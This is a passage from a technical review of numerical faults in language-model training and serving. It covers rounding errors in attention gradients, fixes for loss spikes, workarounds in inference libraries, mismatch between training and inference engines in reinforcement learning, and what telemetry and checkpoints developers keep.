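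4. The resulting error in the query weights' gradient is roughly α*R* Σₜ(error in δₜ). Here α is a constant and *R* is a matrix that looks much the same for different tokens and training steps. The errors therefore add up in one direction, and the weights grow until the loss explodes.

To confirm this, Qiu and Yao changed the number that softmax subtracts from the scores, so that no weight could equal exactly 1. The change doesn't affect the output in exact arithmetic, but it kept GPT-2 small stable for 600,000 steps. They add that attention sinks make the biased rounding more likely, because sinks receive the highest scores.

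It is less clear that this explains the failures users had reported. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, reproduced the collapse with a reimplementation based on Qiu and Yao's code, which kept its running totals in BF16. All six runs collapsed within 1,400 steps. Two runs with the totals in FP32, as in hardware vendors' versions, went 4,900 steps without collapsing, as did two runs with the official FlashAttention-2. The failures users reported may therefore have had another cause, although two runs of that length can't rule out a rarer or later failure.

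In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found a fault in the official FlashAttention-3 software. They trained a 450-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens. After 25 billion tokens, the gradient norm grew a thousandfold, and the final loss was 0.2 nats higher than with FP32 attention. The software reported no invalid numbers. They then froze the model and recomputed only the backward pass of two attention layers in FP32. The gradient norm fell by a factor of more than 100, so nearly all of the gradient had been numerical error.

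Part of the error came from a shortcut in the forward pass that engineers already knew about. FlashAttention-2 had an optional fix, off by default, that nobody had carried over to FlashAttention-3. The rest came from the backward pass, where the gradients of one query's scores should sum to zero. Rounding them to BF16 leaves a small remainder ρ, which adds an error of αρμ to the query's gradient, where μ is the attention-weighted average of the keys.

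In the paper's example, four keys share a first coordinate of 65,536. Their score gradients are 1 + 3/1024, −1, −3/1024 and 0, which sum to zero, so the query gradient should be zero in that coordinate. BF16 rounds the first gradient to 1, so the sum becomes −3/1024. With α = 1/8, the query gradient in that coordinate becomes −24.

Larger keys amplify the error, and the error makes the attention scores grow. The table shows the state of the two affected layers after 33.6 billion tokens, along with the loss at the end of training. "Full repair" is the researchers' method, GProj, which also restores the zero sum after rounding.

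| Attention software | Typical score, layer 5 | Typical score, layer 11 | Queries with over 99.9% of weight on one token, layer 11 | Final loss compared with FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-3 | 12,843 | 51,057 | 99.4% | 0.2 nats higher |
| Forward pass repaired | 39,205 | 49,158 | 99.6% | 0.01–0.02 nats higher |
| Full repair | 8 | 7 | 0% | the same |
| FP32 attention | 7 | 7 | 0% | |

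Full repair added 4.7% to the time per training step, compared with 33% for an efficient FP32 version.

For interpretability, the second row is the most troubling. That run finished with small gradients and an almost normal loss, so an engineer would have had little reason to investigate. But in layer 11, nearly every query put all its attention on one token, a pattern that Chen and colleagues compare to attention sinks. The pattern had developed because of rounding errors in the gradient, but a researcher who studied only the finished model might have looked for its purpose. The model might still have come to depend on the pattern, and only an intervention could show whether it had.

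### Where a patch works and where the fault began

A patch that stops a failure may act on a different part of the model from where the failure starts. Xie and colleagues tested this by adding errors to different parts of a model. In one experiment, they rounded the gradients of the MLP weights or the value weights to four bits and left attention alone. All four runs without QK-norm collapsed, and in each the query weights grew out of control first. With QK-norm, none of four such runs collapsed, even though the rounding continued.

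They also ran the reverse experiment, leaving the BF16 fault in place and replacing the faulty gradients with clean ones in just one part of the network. Clean gradients for the queries and keys prevented collapse in all four architectures tested, but clean gradients for the MLPs didn't. The success of QK-norm is therefore evidence about how a failure develops, not about where it starts.

The size of the error mattered less than its consistency. All five runs collapsed when the added error kept its natural signs, but none of the four runs collapsed when the researchers scrambled the signs at the same magnitude. Telemetry that records only the size of rounding errors would miss this difference, so a useful log would also record whether each head's average error keeps the same sign from step to step.

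### DeepSeek-V4's two fixes

Developers don't know why some of their patches work. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two mixture-of-experts models with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, describes loss spikes that came back after rollbacks. The spikes consistently coincided with outliers in the mixture-of-experts layers. The router, which chooses the MLPs that process each token, seemed to make the outliers worse.

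In DeepSeek's first fix, anticipatory routing, the model at step *t* processes the text with its current parameters θₜ but uses routing choices that it computed earlier with older parameters, θₜ₋Δₜ. When the software detects a loss spike, it rolls training back a short way and switches this mode on for a while before returning to normal. The mode adds about 20% to training time while it is active. DeepSeek describes the overall overhead as negligible because the mode runs only after spikes.

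The second fix was to apply SwiGLU clamping, with the limits given above, throughout the training of both models. DeepSeek reports that clamping eliminated the outliers and helped considerably with stability, and that neither fix made the models worse. But its account of the fixes doesn't give the number of spikes with and without them, the value of Δ*t*, or the layers or experts affected. DeepSeek also says that a full theoretical understanding of why the fixes work "remains an open question".

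DeepSeek suspects that outliers and routing make each other worse. Researchers could test this by replaying the same batches from a checkpoint just before a spike in four ways: unchanged, with delayed routing, with clamping, and with both. If delayed routing alone kept the outliers small, the router must help create them. If the outliers still grew but the loss didn't spike, the router would affect only the damage they do. Recording which experts and tokens produced the first extreme values would then show whether those experts or tokens had anything in common.

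### Which patches point to something the model computes?

The centering patch, Qiu and Yao's change to softmax and the zero-sum repair to FlashAttention-3 would make no difference in exact arithmetic, so their success points to a numerical problem. The other patches change what the model computes or what training rewards, so they might work by suppressing either a rounding error or something useful.

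Raising the precision can help separate these possibilities. In the time-bomb experiments, FP32 stopped the failure but not the growth in logits, which came from Adam. In the FlashAttention-3 experiments, FP32 stopped the growth. Neither case appears to involve anything the model had learned about language.

Attention scores can also be large because the model uses them. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured a largest score of about 4,800 in Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Between 26 and 28 heads had scores above Kimi K2's QK-clip threshold of 100. The paper identifies them as attention-sink heads and calls them "large by design". Further training with three different optimizers changed the largest score by no more than 1%.

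Clipping such a head could damage it. The patch would divide every score in the head by 48 to bring 4,800 down to 100. If the sink had scored 48 higher than one other token, the gap would shrink to 1, and the sink's share of their combined weight would fall from almost 100% to 73%. The head would then add content to the residual stream when it should do nothing. The researchers avoided this by setting each head's threshold 10% above the largest score in its first ten steps. A list of the heads that a fixed threshold would clip could be useful to interpretability researchers, since most of those heads in this model are sink heads.

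The evidence doesn't settle whether SwiGLU clamping removes a mechanism as well as a numerical hazard. It might, because the multiplication inside an MLP is one place where a network can create massive activations, which help to form attention sinks in standard models. But DeepSeek-V4 gives each head a learned sink term, so its heads have another way to do nothing and may not need massive activations. Clamping also doesn't rule them out, because the output matrix can still add many clamped values into a large one. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models also clamp their MLPs, and one of them still had massive activations in the survey described in the previous section.

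### Patches that remove the evidence

If developers apply a patch from the first step, they may never find out whether the model needed it. DeepSeek normalized queries and keys in the V4 models and therefore left out QK-clip, so its training logs can't show how large the attention scores would have become without the normalization. The time-bomb experiments used QK-norm in every run to exclude spikes that start in attention. This made the results easier to interpret, but the experiments couldn't show how the two kinds of failure interact.

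A patch that stays off until something goes wrong preserves more evidence than one that is always on. Xie and colleagues built QK-Guard, which monitors attention scores and switches on QK-norm when they first cross a threshold. In 12 comparisons on GPT-2, the final losses were within 0.03 nats of those from runs that used QK-norm throughout. Its activation is also a natural time to save a checkpoint. Anticipatory routing offers a similar opportunity because a spike triggers it.

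Where developers want permanent protection, they can record how strongly each patch acts. For z-loss, they can log ln *Z*; for QK-clip, γ for each head; and for clamping, the share of values that reach the limit in each layer. With QK-norm and soft-capping, the software would have to record values before the patch changes them. These records are small compared with the activations, so storing them would take little space.

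Developers could also train a small copy without the patch, but a short run may end before the serious problems appear. This happened when the time-bomb researchers trained their 28-million-parameter model on only 4 billion tokens.

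## Workarounds in inference software

The people who serve a released model rarely retrain it. They work around its peculiarities in inference libraries, the programs that load a model's weights and generate text. Libraries such as vLLM, SGLang and Hugging Face's Transformers convert each prompt into tokens, group requests from different users into batches, run the network and choose each new token from the resulting probabilities. Much of the arithmetic happens in kernels, small programs written for a particular kind of processor.

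One library may support hundreds of models with mostly shared code, so a condition in the code that applies to only one model family is a hint that the family behaves differently. Users describe the symptoms in the library's issue tracker, and developers list what they changed and when in the release notes.

### How to read a workaround

The four details that matter are the symptom, the condition that triggers the workaround, the quantity it alters and the models it affects. A clamp in Hugging Face's code for T5, a family of Google models that turn one text into another, is a good example. Users wanted to run T5 in FP16, a 16-bit format with 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits. The largest number FP16 can hold is 65,504, and anything larger becomes infinity.

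| Detail | In the T5 code | What a researcher could check |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | The loss and logits become "not a number" | Where the first invalid value appears |
| Trigger | FP16 arithmetic and an infinite entry in the residual stream | Whether the failure also occurs in formats with a wider range |
| Quantity altered | Residual-stream entries after attention and MLP modules, limited to ±64,504 | Which coordinates and tokens reach the limit |
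| Models affected | All the original T5 models except the smallest, and the later versions | What is different about the smallest model |

### Overflow in T5

*T5 fp16 issue is fixed*, the Hugging Face forum post that announced the clamp, traces the failure to infinite values. In every affected model, these appeared after the last matrix multiplication in an MLP. In three of the larger models, they also appeared where attention adds its output to the residual stream. The next normalization layer then divided infinity by infinity, which is undefined.

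According to *Flax checkpoint with float16 dtype outputs nan*, the related model Flan-T5 gave sensible outputs in FP32 and BF16 but failed in FP16. BF16 has fewer fraction bits than FP16 but a far wider range, so the failure must come from the size of the values, not coarse rounding.

The clamp did little harm to the quality of news summaries in the first tests. The developer scored the summaries by ROUGE-2, which measures how many two-word sequences they share with a reference summary. T5-base scored 18.37 in FP16 with the clamp and 18.39 in FP32, and T5-large scored 19.27 and 19.23, respectively.

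Normalization may explain why. Suppose a 1,024-entry vector has one entry of 100,000 and the rest are 1. FP16 turns the large entry into infinity, and the clamp brings it back to 64,504. After normalization, that entry is about 32 whether it started as 100,000 or 64,504, and the others rise only from 0.0003 to 0.0005. If two entries overflow, however, the clamp makes them equal, so their original ratio is lost.

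In *training with fp16 precision gives nan in longt5*, a user later found that training a related model with the clamp gave much worse results than FP32. A maintainer had explained earlier in the thread that T5 was trained in BF16 and seemed to need values too large for FP16.

The trigger condition was also too narrow. Another user was training in mixed precision, where the MLP's last multiplication runs in FP16 but the addition to the residual stream runs in FP32. The multiplication produced an infinity, but the code checked the format only after the addition, when the values were already in FP32, so the clamp never ran.

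None of these posts identifies the coordinates or tokens that overflowed. The massive activations that Sun and colleagues traced in more recent models also come from an early MLP, so T5's overflow could be an earlier case of the same phenomenon. Researchers could check by running T5 in FP32 and recording every value above 65,504. *t5 large fp16 produces nan in loss* describes a debugging option, built by Hugging Face's developers, that does part of this by stopping a run at the first invalid value and printing the operations leading up to it.

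### Required start tokens

Many models expect a special start-of-text token before the prompt, and inference code has to add it. For example, EleutherAI's evaluation harness, a program for running benchmarks, adds the token automatically for Google's Gemma models because they score lower without it. This workaround changes only the input.

Gemma may need the start token as an attention sink, since a head in Gemma 7B is known to attend to this token when no other token is relevant. But Sun and colleagues found that almost any token develops massive activations when it comes first, so an ordinary word might serve as the sink instead. A researcher could run Gemma on the same texts with the start token, without it, and with another token in its place, then compare the loss and the attention on the first position. If the loss rose without the start token even though a sink still formed there,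 the model would need the start token for some other reason.

### The sink term in gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss models needed new kernels when they came out in August 2025, because every attention head has a learned term in its softmax. *Implementing Flash-Attention with Softmax Offset (Sinks)* gives the weight on token *i* as

*P*ᵢ = exp(*S*ᵢ) / (Σⱼ exp(*S*ⱼ) + β)

where *S* is an attention score and β is a positive number learned separately for each head. In the earlier example of a head with nothing to fetch, three ordinary tokens had scores of 1, 0 and 0. If β is 148, their weights add up to only 0.03, and the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. A kernel that left out β would make the weights add up to 1 and the output 32 times as large.

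MIT HAN Lab reports that OpenAI's model card credits the StreamingLLM work for this design. The term may be especially useful because half of the models' layers can attend only to a window of 128 tokens (vLLM, 2025). In those layers, the first token soon falls outside the window and can't serve as a sink, but β is always available.

FlashAttention adds up the softmax denominator block by block, so the kernel has to include β in the total. vLLM's developers brought in special kernels for this, and LMSYS's *SGLang for gpt-oss* (2025) describes modifying the FlashAttention-3 kernels for the same purpose. Some users had incompatible versions. RekklesAI reported on Hugging Face that vLLM crashed because it passed an "s_aux" argument to a FlashAttention function that didn't accept it.

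An ordinary version conflict caused the crash, but a researcher who looked up the unfamiliar argument would find a real feature of the model. OpenAI had already documented this feature. The learned values are still useful data because anyone can read them from the weights and compare heads, although the effect of β also depends on how large a head's scores usually are.

### A workaround that hid a second bug

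A workaround can also lead away from the model altogether. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why users of its Claude models began to report worse answers in August 2025. Three separate infrastructure bugs overlapped:

| Bug | Began | Models affected | Effect | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Some requests went to servers configured for million-token contexts | From September 4 |
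| Output corruption | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious syntax errors in code | September 2 |
| Faulty token selection | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The most probable token sometimes disappeared | September 4 and 12 |

The routing error at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to Anthropic's load balancing on August 29 increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users had a much worse experience than others.

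The token-selection bug had a longer history. Claude chooses each token at random from the most probable candidates. On Google's TPUs, the software has to sort candidates spread over many chips.

1. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should always choose that token. They added a workaround.
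2. They later found a cause. The model computed probabilities in BF16, but the compiler, which translates the code for the chip, converted some operations to FP32. Different operations could therefore disagree about which token was the most probable. For example, probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4005 are different in FP32 but round to the same number in BF16.
3. In August 2025, they rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary.
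4. This exposed a second bug. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The workaround had been hiding it.

The second bug was hard to isolate because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which had become fast enough to use, and moved some other operations to FP32.

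The engineers reproduced the fault in a short piece of code that gave correct results on ordinary processors, which is strong evidence that the fault was in the compiled software and not in Claude's weights. The extent of the damage is less certain, because Anthropic never reproduced this bug on Sonnet 4 and doesn't report what share of requests either of the token-corrupting bugs affected.

Anthropic's tests missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

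Someone studying Claude's internals could easily have mistaken a Thai word in an English answer for a sign that a language feature was active at the wrong time. Running the same prompts on Amazon's or Google's platform would have been a quick check, since neither token bug affected the versions of Claude served there. The December workaround shows that finding one real cause doesn't rule out another. Before removing the workaround, engineers would have needed to repeat the original test at many batch sizes.

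### When two engines disagree about a token

Reinforcement learning makes software differences easier to measure, because it usually runs the same weights in two programs. An inference engine such as vLLM generates answers. A training engine such as PyTorch's FSDP then recomputes the probability of each token and adjusts the weights to favour answers that earned a high reward. For each token, the gap between the two engines is

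δ = ln *p*_train − ln *p*_infer

The gap between the probabilities that the inference and training software give the same token should be zero when the weights are the same. But Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found tokens to which vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP a probability of 0. At ByteDance, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) began to suspect that this gap was the cause after four training runs collapsed and the usual remedies failed.

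*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested whether the gap alone could cause a collapse. The researchers built an inference engine that matched the training engine bit for bit and compared it with vLLM on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. With vLLM, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the reward on a held-out mathematics test fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the matching engine, the two rewards rose to 0.753 and 0.534.

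The paper also illustrates the gap with a single sentence. Qwen3-8B wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers", and the two engines gave nearly the same probabilities for most of the tokens. After "states", however, the training engine gave its highest probability, 0.56, to a colon and a line break.

### Which tokens carry the gap

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, prove that the gap can be larger for less probable tokens. If the engines' logits differ by at most a small amount ε, then approximately

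|δ| ≤ 2ε(1 − *p*)

With an ε of 0.01, the limit is 0.0002 for a token with a probability of 0.99 and 0.02 for one with a probability of 0.01. The error is also biased, because an upward error makes a rare token more likely to be chosen. The rare tokens that appear in answers therefore tend to be ones to which the inference engine gave too high a probability.

This pattern doesn't mean that the network's arithmetic is noisier when it is unsure. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared the engines' log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), instead of their probabilities. If the log-odds differ by *e*, the ratio of the two probabilities is

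*p*_train / *p*_infer = 1 + (1 − *p*_train)(exp(*e*) − 1)

When *e* is 1, the ratio is 1.86 for a token with a probability of 0.5 but only 1.02 for one with a probability of 0.99. Yu and colleagues found that the typical size of *e* changed by less than a factor of two across tokens whose uncertainty, 1 − *p*, varied by six orders of magnitude. Ranking tokens by δ would therefore mostly find places where the model was unsure, so *e* is better for finding unusual computations.

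Mixture-of-experts models have far more extreme values of *e* than the dense model that Yu and colleagues used for comparison, where the differences looked like ordinary BF16 rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can make the router select another expert, which changes everything after that layer. The extreme values became more common as the engines selected different experts in more layers. Tokens with extreme values could interest people who study routing, because they show where the router was nearly tied.

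### Attempts to close the gap

Most fixes limit the damage to training and leave the gap in place. Importance sampling multiplies each token's gradient by *p*_train/*p*_infer, which corrects for tokens that the inference engine chose too often or too rarely. A few enormous ratios can dominate the update, so most versions limit them. Yu and colleagues compared several methods by average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with three runs for each:

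| Fix | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 68.3% |
| Exact ratio | 32.5% | 68.7% |
| Ratio with a fixed cap | 31.4% | 69.1% |
| Tokens with extreme ratios ignored (IcePop) | 34.2% | 69.0% |
| FP16 instead of BF16 | 31.0% | 68.5% |
| Ratio with a cap that tightens as confidence rises | 34.8% | 69.9% |

Yu and colleagues proposed the last method, and its lead over IcePop is under one point in both models.

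Engineers have also tried to remove the cause of the mismatch. In *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (2026), Yao and colleagues report patching vLLM to run its output layer in FP32 and to return the probabilities it actually used. This reduced the gap between the rollout and training engines but didn't eliminate it. The largest gaps grew with answer length and with differences in how the two engines divided the model among processors.

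Researchers disagree about whether the mismatch is fixed noise. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) separated numerical differences between the training and inference engines from the effect of stale weights, which arises when the inference engine uses an older copy of the model. The numerical part stayed roughly constant during training, while the effect of stale weights grew. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues instead that the mismatch depends strongly on the model's current weights, and that smaller updates can suppress it.

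Both could be right, since the runs in the first paper lasted only 40 steps and used models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Measuring the gap on the same texts at successive checkpoints of a longer run would help settle this. If the gap grew even with identical weights in both engines, something in the model would be making it more sensitive to rounding. SWIFT's *Training Inference Mismatch* documents a setting that already does some of this logging, recording the mismatch without changing the training.

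### Batch size as a rival explanation

A single engine can give different answers to the same prompt, so a difference between two engines' outputs may have little to do with their designs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that this happens even at temperature zero. The main cause is that batch size varies with demand, and kernels add numbers in a different order at different batch sizes.

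The order of addition matters because each partial sum is rounded. In BF16, 1 + 1 + 256 gives 258, but 256 + 1 + 1 gives 256 because each 1 is lost to rounding. One such difference can change which token ranks highest, and the rest of the answer then depends on that token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, which produce long chains of thought.

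The remedy is a batch-invariant kernel, which adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. According to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), sending one prompt 1,000 times produced 80 different outputs with ordinary kernels and one with batch-invariant kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials with SGLang's normal settings and one with the deterministic setting. That setting slowed generation by about 34% on average with the two faster attention kernels, so LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging.

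A deterministic engine can still produce results that consistently differ from the training engine's, so researchers need two comparisons. They can first run the same text through one engine in batches of different sizes to see how much of the gap batching could explain. They can then use batch-invariant kernels and compare the two engines again. Any remaining gap comes from other differences, such as the kernels themselves. These differences can also affect training. When vLLM (2025) demonstrated training with bitwise-identical engines, the reward was lower in the comparison run, whose engines used different kernels.

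### What a search of repositories could find

All three workarounds are easy to find by searching code, because the T5 clamp contains a test for infinite values, the gpt-oss kernels have an unusual argument, and the Gemma rule includes the name of a model family. A systematic search could look for clamps, tests for invalid numbers, single layers that run in higher precision, and conditions that apply to one model family. Searching comments for words such as "workaround" or "hack" would find more, and the change history would often lead to the original bug report.

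The most useful result would be a table of workarounds by model, with the four details for each and a short input that reproduces the symptom. A model family that needs similar workarounds in several independent libraries would be a good candidate for study. Release notes can help researchers find these similarities. Those that PyUp reproduces for Sockeye, a translation toolkit, describe an option that clamps attention and feed-forward outputs much as the T5 code does. But libraries copy code from one another, so researchers would have to check that similar workarounds were written in response to separate failures.

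Old workarounds also need testing before anyone counts them, because the fault may no longer exist or, as at Anthropic, there may be more than one fault. A search of public repositories would miss the private code that companies use to serve their own models. Software-engineering researchers already mine repositories to classify bugs, but it is unclear whether anyone has searched them systematically for clues about how models work.

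## Who holds the data and what is thrown away

Outsiders can't search private serving code, among other records. Several kinds of organization hold telemetry, and each sees a different part of a model's training and deployment.

| Holder | What it can record | What it can't normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Closed labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic | Training logs, checkpoints and serving failures | Some user conversations, because of privacy controls |
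| Open-model projects | Training logs, checkpoints and abandoned experiments | What happens after someone downloads the model |
| Companies that host open models | Crashes, invalid numbers and activations on real requests | The training run |
| Library maintainers | Bug reports, patches and their history | Prompts and activations, unless a user posts them |
| Chip makers | Faults in processors, compilers and kernels | What the network was computing at the time |
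| People who quantize open models | Error maps, and activations on calibration texts | The training run and real requests |

Several organizations can hold evidence of the same fault. When Claude dropped its most probable token, Anthropic saw the bad answers, but the fault was in software compiled for Google's chips. Other faults are so rare that a single holder may never notice them. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes one that appeared in about one run in ten, roughly once every 10,000 steps. The measured size of the output layer's weights suddenly collapsed because the software made an arithmetic error when it split a calculation across processors. Marin, an open-model project, found the fault by running its hardware heavily for a month before launch and checking many plots by hand.

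### K2-Horizon's inventory

The release of *K2-Horizon* is probably the most complete public inventory, with 380 checkpoints, logs from 58 training runs, 23 quantized builds, 21.6 TB of training data and 17 code repositories. The last column below is calculated as if every checkpoint were as large as the model's final weights.

| Model | Checkpoints | Logged runs | Final weights | All checkpoints |
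|---|---|---|---|---|
| 375B | 68 | 8 | 758 GB | 52 TB |
| 36B-A4B | 69 | 7 | 75 GB | 5.2 TB |
| 32B | 69 | 7 | 70 GB | 4.8 TB |
| 7B | 70 | 14 | 18 GB | 1.3 TB |
| 3.7B | 68 | 11 | 10 GB | 0.7 TB |
| 0.9B | 36 | 11 | 2.2 GB | 0.08 TB |

With the weights and the training data, a researcher can calculate the loss on any token at any released checkpoint. The inventory lists no quantization error maps, but a researcher could make them by comparing the quantized builds with the full-precision weights. The inventory also doesn't list the optimizer's saved state, which a researcher would need to resume training exactly where it stopped.

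### What other developers publish

Marin publishes its records while training is still under way. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) links to a public dashboard, a live report of the training measurements, and a GitHub page with the model's architecture, data and predicted loss. The predicted loss is especially useful for finding anomalies because anyone can see when the run departs from it. An earlier Marin model with 129 billion parameters finished within 1% of its predicted loss.

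The project also files oddities as public issues. In one small test model, the largest spike in the token embeddings' gradient was about 6 times the median. Raising the embeddings' learning rate by 20% made it about 60 times the median, and raising it by 40% made it about 700 times. Dial also reports that the loss blew up in long runs without z-loss, even though the optimizer limited the size of the output matrix. The logits still grew because the learned gain in the normalization layer just before that matrix kept growing. An outsider could study either problem on a small model.

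Other open projects differ mainly in how many checkpoints they keep. Ai2, a non-profit institute, released thousands of intermediate checkpoints with its OLMo 2 models, and Interconnects' *Olmo 3* lists checkpoints, training logs, data and code for their successor. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on a model trained on AMD processors, describes releasing checkpoints from every major training stage. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) does the same for the stages after pre-training, with one repository for each. Researchers can use stage checkpoints to find what changed during each stage, but not when in the stage it changed.

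These choices determine which models researchers study. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares the order in which models acquire skills. The comparison required closely spaced checkpoints, so the study used models from OLMo, Pythia and LLM360, the project behind K2-Horizon.

Developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish the finished weights and usually a technical report, but not the full training record. Closed labs also withhold the weights, and outsiders mostly learn about internal failures when a company chooses to publish an account, as Anthropic did with its three serving bugs. *K2-V2* states that the data, infrastructure and training dynamics of frontier models have increasingly become "black boxes".

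Even a complete record of the final run would leave out much of the work. Ai2's *omai compute now live* estimates that exploratory work takes up 82% of the training effort in some cases, though Ai2 has an interest in promoting open development. Anomalies are also likely to turn up in failed experiments. Researchers who share their experiments may still leave out the telemetry. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) publishes a table with the hypothesis, status and score of every trial, but deliberately omits the raw event logs.

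### The cost of keeping per-token losses

In the training log of K2-Horizon's largest model, each loss value is the average of 33.6 million per-token losses. At four bytes each, the averages for all 450,000 pre-training steps would fit in 1.8 MB.

Pre-training used 15.1 trillion tokens, so keeping every loss at two bytes each would take

15.1 × 10¹² × 2 bytes ≈ 30 TB

Storing the losses would take about 40 times as much space as the finished model. At $20 per terabyte per month, storage would cost about $600 a month, which is tiny compared with the cost of training. FP16 would be precise enough, since its values are about 0.002 nats apart around a loss of 3 nats, and it could still record the 610-nat loss on "Commandery".

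A project could save most of this space by keeping only the highest 0.1% of losses. Each would need ten bytes, eight to locate the token in the training data and two for the loss.

| Losses kept | Total size |
|---|---|
| Average for each step | 1.8 MB |
| A fixed sample of 0.1% of tokens | 30 GB |
| The worst 0.1% of tokens | 150 GB |
| Every token | 30 TB |

Rare names and typing errors would fill much of the worst-token file, because they are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong. The fixed sample would help by showing the normal range of losses. If a formula chooses the sample's positions, the software can recompute them later instead of storing them, so the sample needs only two bytes per token.

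The worst-token file would also be too small during a severe spike. In K2-Horizon's largest model, 0.1% of a batch is about 34,000 tokens, but the spike near step 199,555 could have affected more than 5 million. The software could therefore save every token's loss whenever the batch's average loss crosses the spike threshold, which would take 67 MB per step.

These files are useful only if researchers can find the text again. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the Ling models, describes a way of handling loss spikes that makes this harder. The software skips the update and scatters the batch's data at random among later batches. Unless the log records where each example went, nobody can reconstruct the training order.

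Even a good log may not identify the training example behind a loss spike, because there may not be one. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that the developers of a family of chemistry models couldn't trace their loss spikes to particular training data. They prevented the spikes by moving the normalization layers and lowering the optimizer's β₂. A record of the worst tokens would have given them specific examples to test, but these changes worked, which suggests that the data were not the main problem.

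### Checkpoints and discarded branches

Checkpoints take up much more space than losses. K2-Horizon's software writes a checkpoint about every 250 steps, but the team usually keeps only one for every 5,000 steps. For the largest model's pre-training, this reduces about 1,800 checkpoints to 90.

| Checkpoints kept | Weights only | Everything needed to resume training |
|---|---|---|
| One every 5,000 steps | 68 TB | 410 TB |
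| One every 250 steps | 1,400 TB | 8,200 TB |

The last column is calculated at 12 bytes per parameter, which covers the weights and Adam's two running averages in FP32. Deleting most checkpoints is therefore much easier to justify than discarding per-token losses, but it can destroy the best evidence of a failure.

Training from the checkpoint at step 199,500 repeatedly produced the spike near step 199,555, but on the usual schedule the team would keep only the checkpoint at step 195,000. Retraining from there to the spike would take roughly 15,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 180 from step 199,500, if each GPU sustained 400 trillion operations per second. The longer run might also fail to reproduce the spike, as the restart from step 196,000 did. The team also copies completed checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage, so some that it deletes from its own cluster may survive there.

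A better rule would be to keep the last full checkpoint before each rollback. For the 40 rollbacks in the largest model's pre-training, this would take about 180 TB. LLM360 did something similar with an earlier 65-billion-parameter model. According to *LLM360 K2* (2025), the developers let training continue briefly after each of two large spikes before returning to an earlier checkpoint. They released the post-spike checkpoints separately so that others could study them.

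Checkpoints saved at regular intervals can also miss events early in training. K2-Horizon's largest model passed 5 billion tokens around step 150, before its first scheduled checkpoint. If its induction heads had formed by then, as they had in the models Olsson and colleagues studied, no checkpoint recorded the change. Pythia's schedule is better suited to capturing early changes. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses Pythia checkpoints that include steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512.

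K2-Horizon's team kept the losses from its discarded branches, so it could count the spikes in them. Marin's retrospective on a 32-billion-parameter model goes further by linking to the records of its failed attempts. When spikes became unavoidable around step 80,000, Marin's team tried rebuilding the optimizer's state and then switching to the Muon optimizer. Neither fix worked for long, and the final model includes no training from either attempt.

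The project later abandoned another 32,000 training steps. Near the end of that attempt, the training loss moved to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on separate test text didn't change. A poor shuffling method had caused the shift by grouping similar data together. The finished model's history doesn't show this shift.

Some measurements are missing because nobody recorded them at the time. Marin added more instruments to the same run only after its loss had begun to spike. The new measurements showed that the size of the optimizer's updates always jumped before the gradient norm did. Because the gradient norm gave K2-Horizon's team such poor warning, other projects have good reason to log update sizes from the first step.

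### Records from deployment

Once people are using a model, its developers can't simply keep every input that causes a failure. A prompt may contain medical details, a company's source code or information about someone who never used the service.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets organizations collect personal data only for specified purposes and keep it in identifiable form only as long as those purposes require. The law sets no fixed number of days, and it allows longer storage for scientific research with suitable safeguards. Providers' own terms vary by product and contract, and some business customers can arrange for the provider not to store their prompts.

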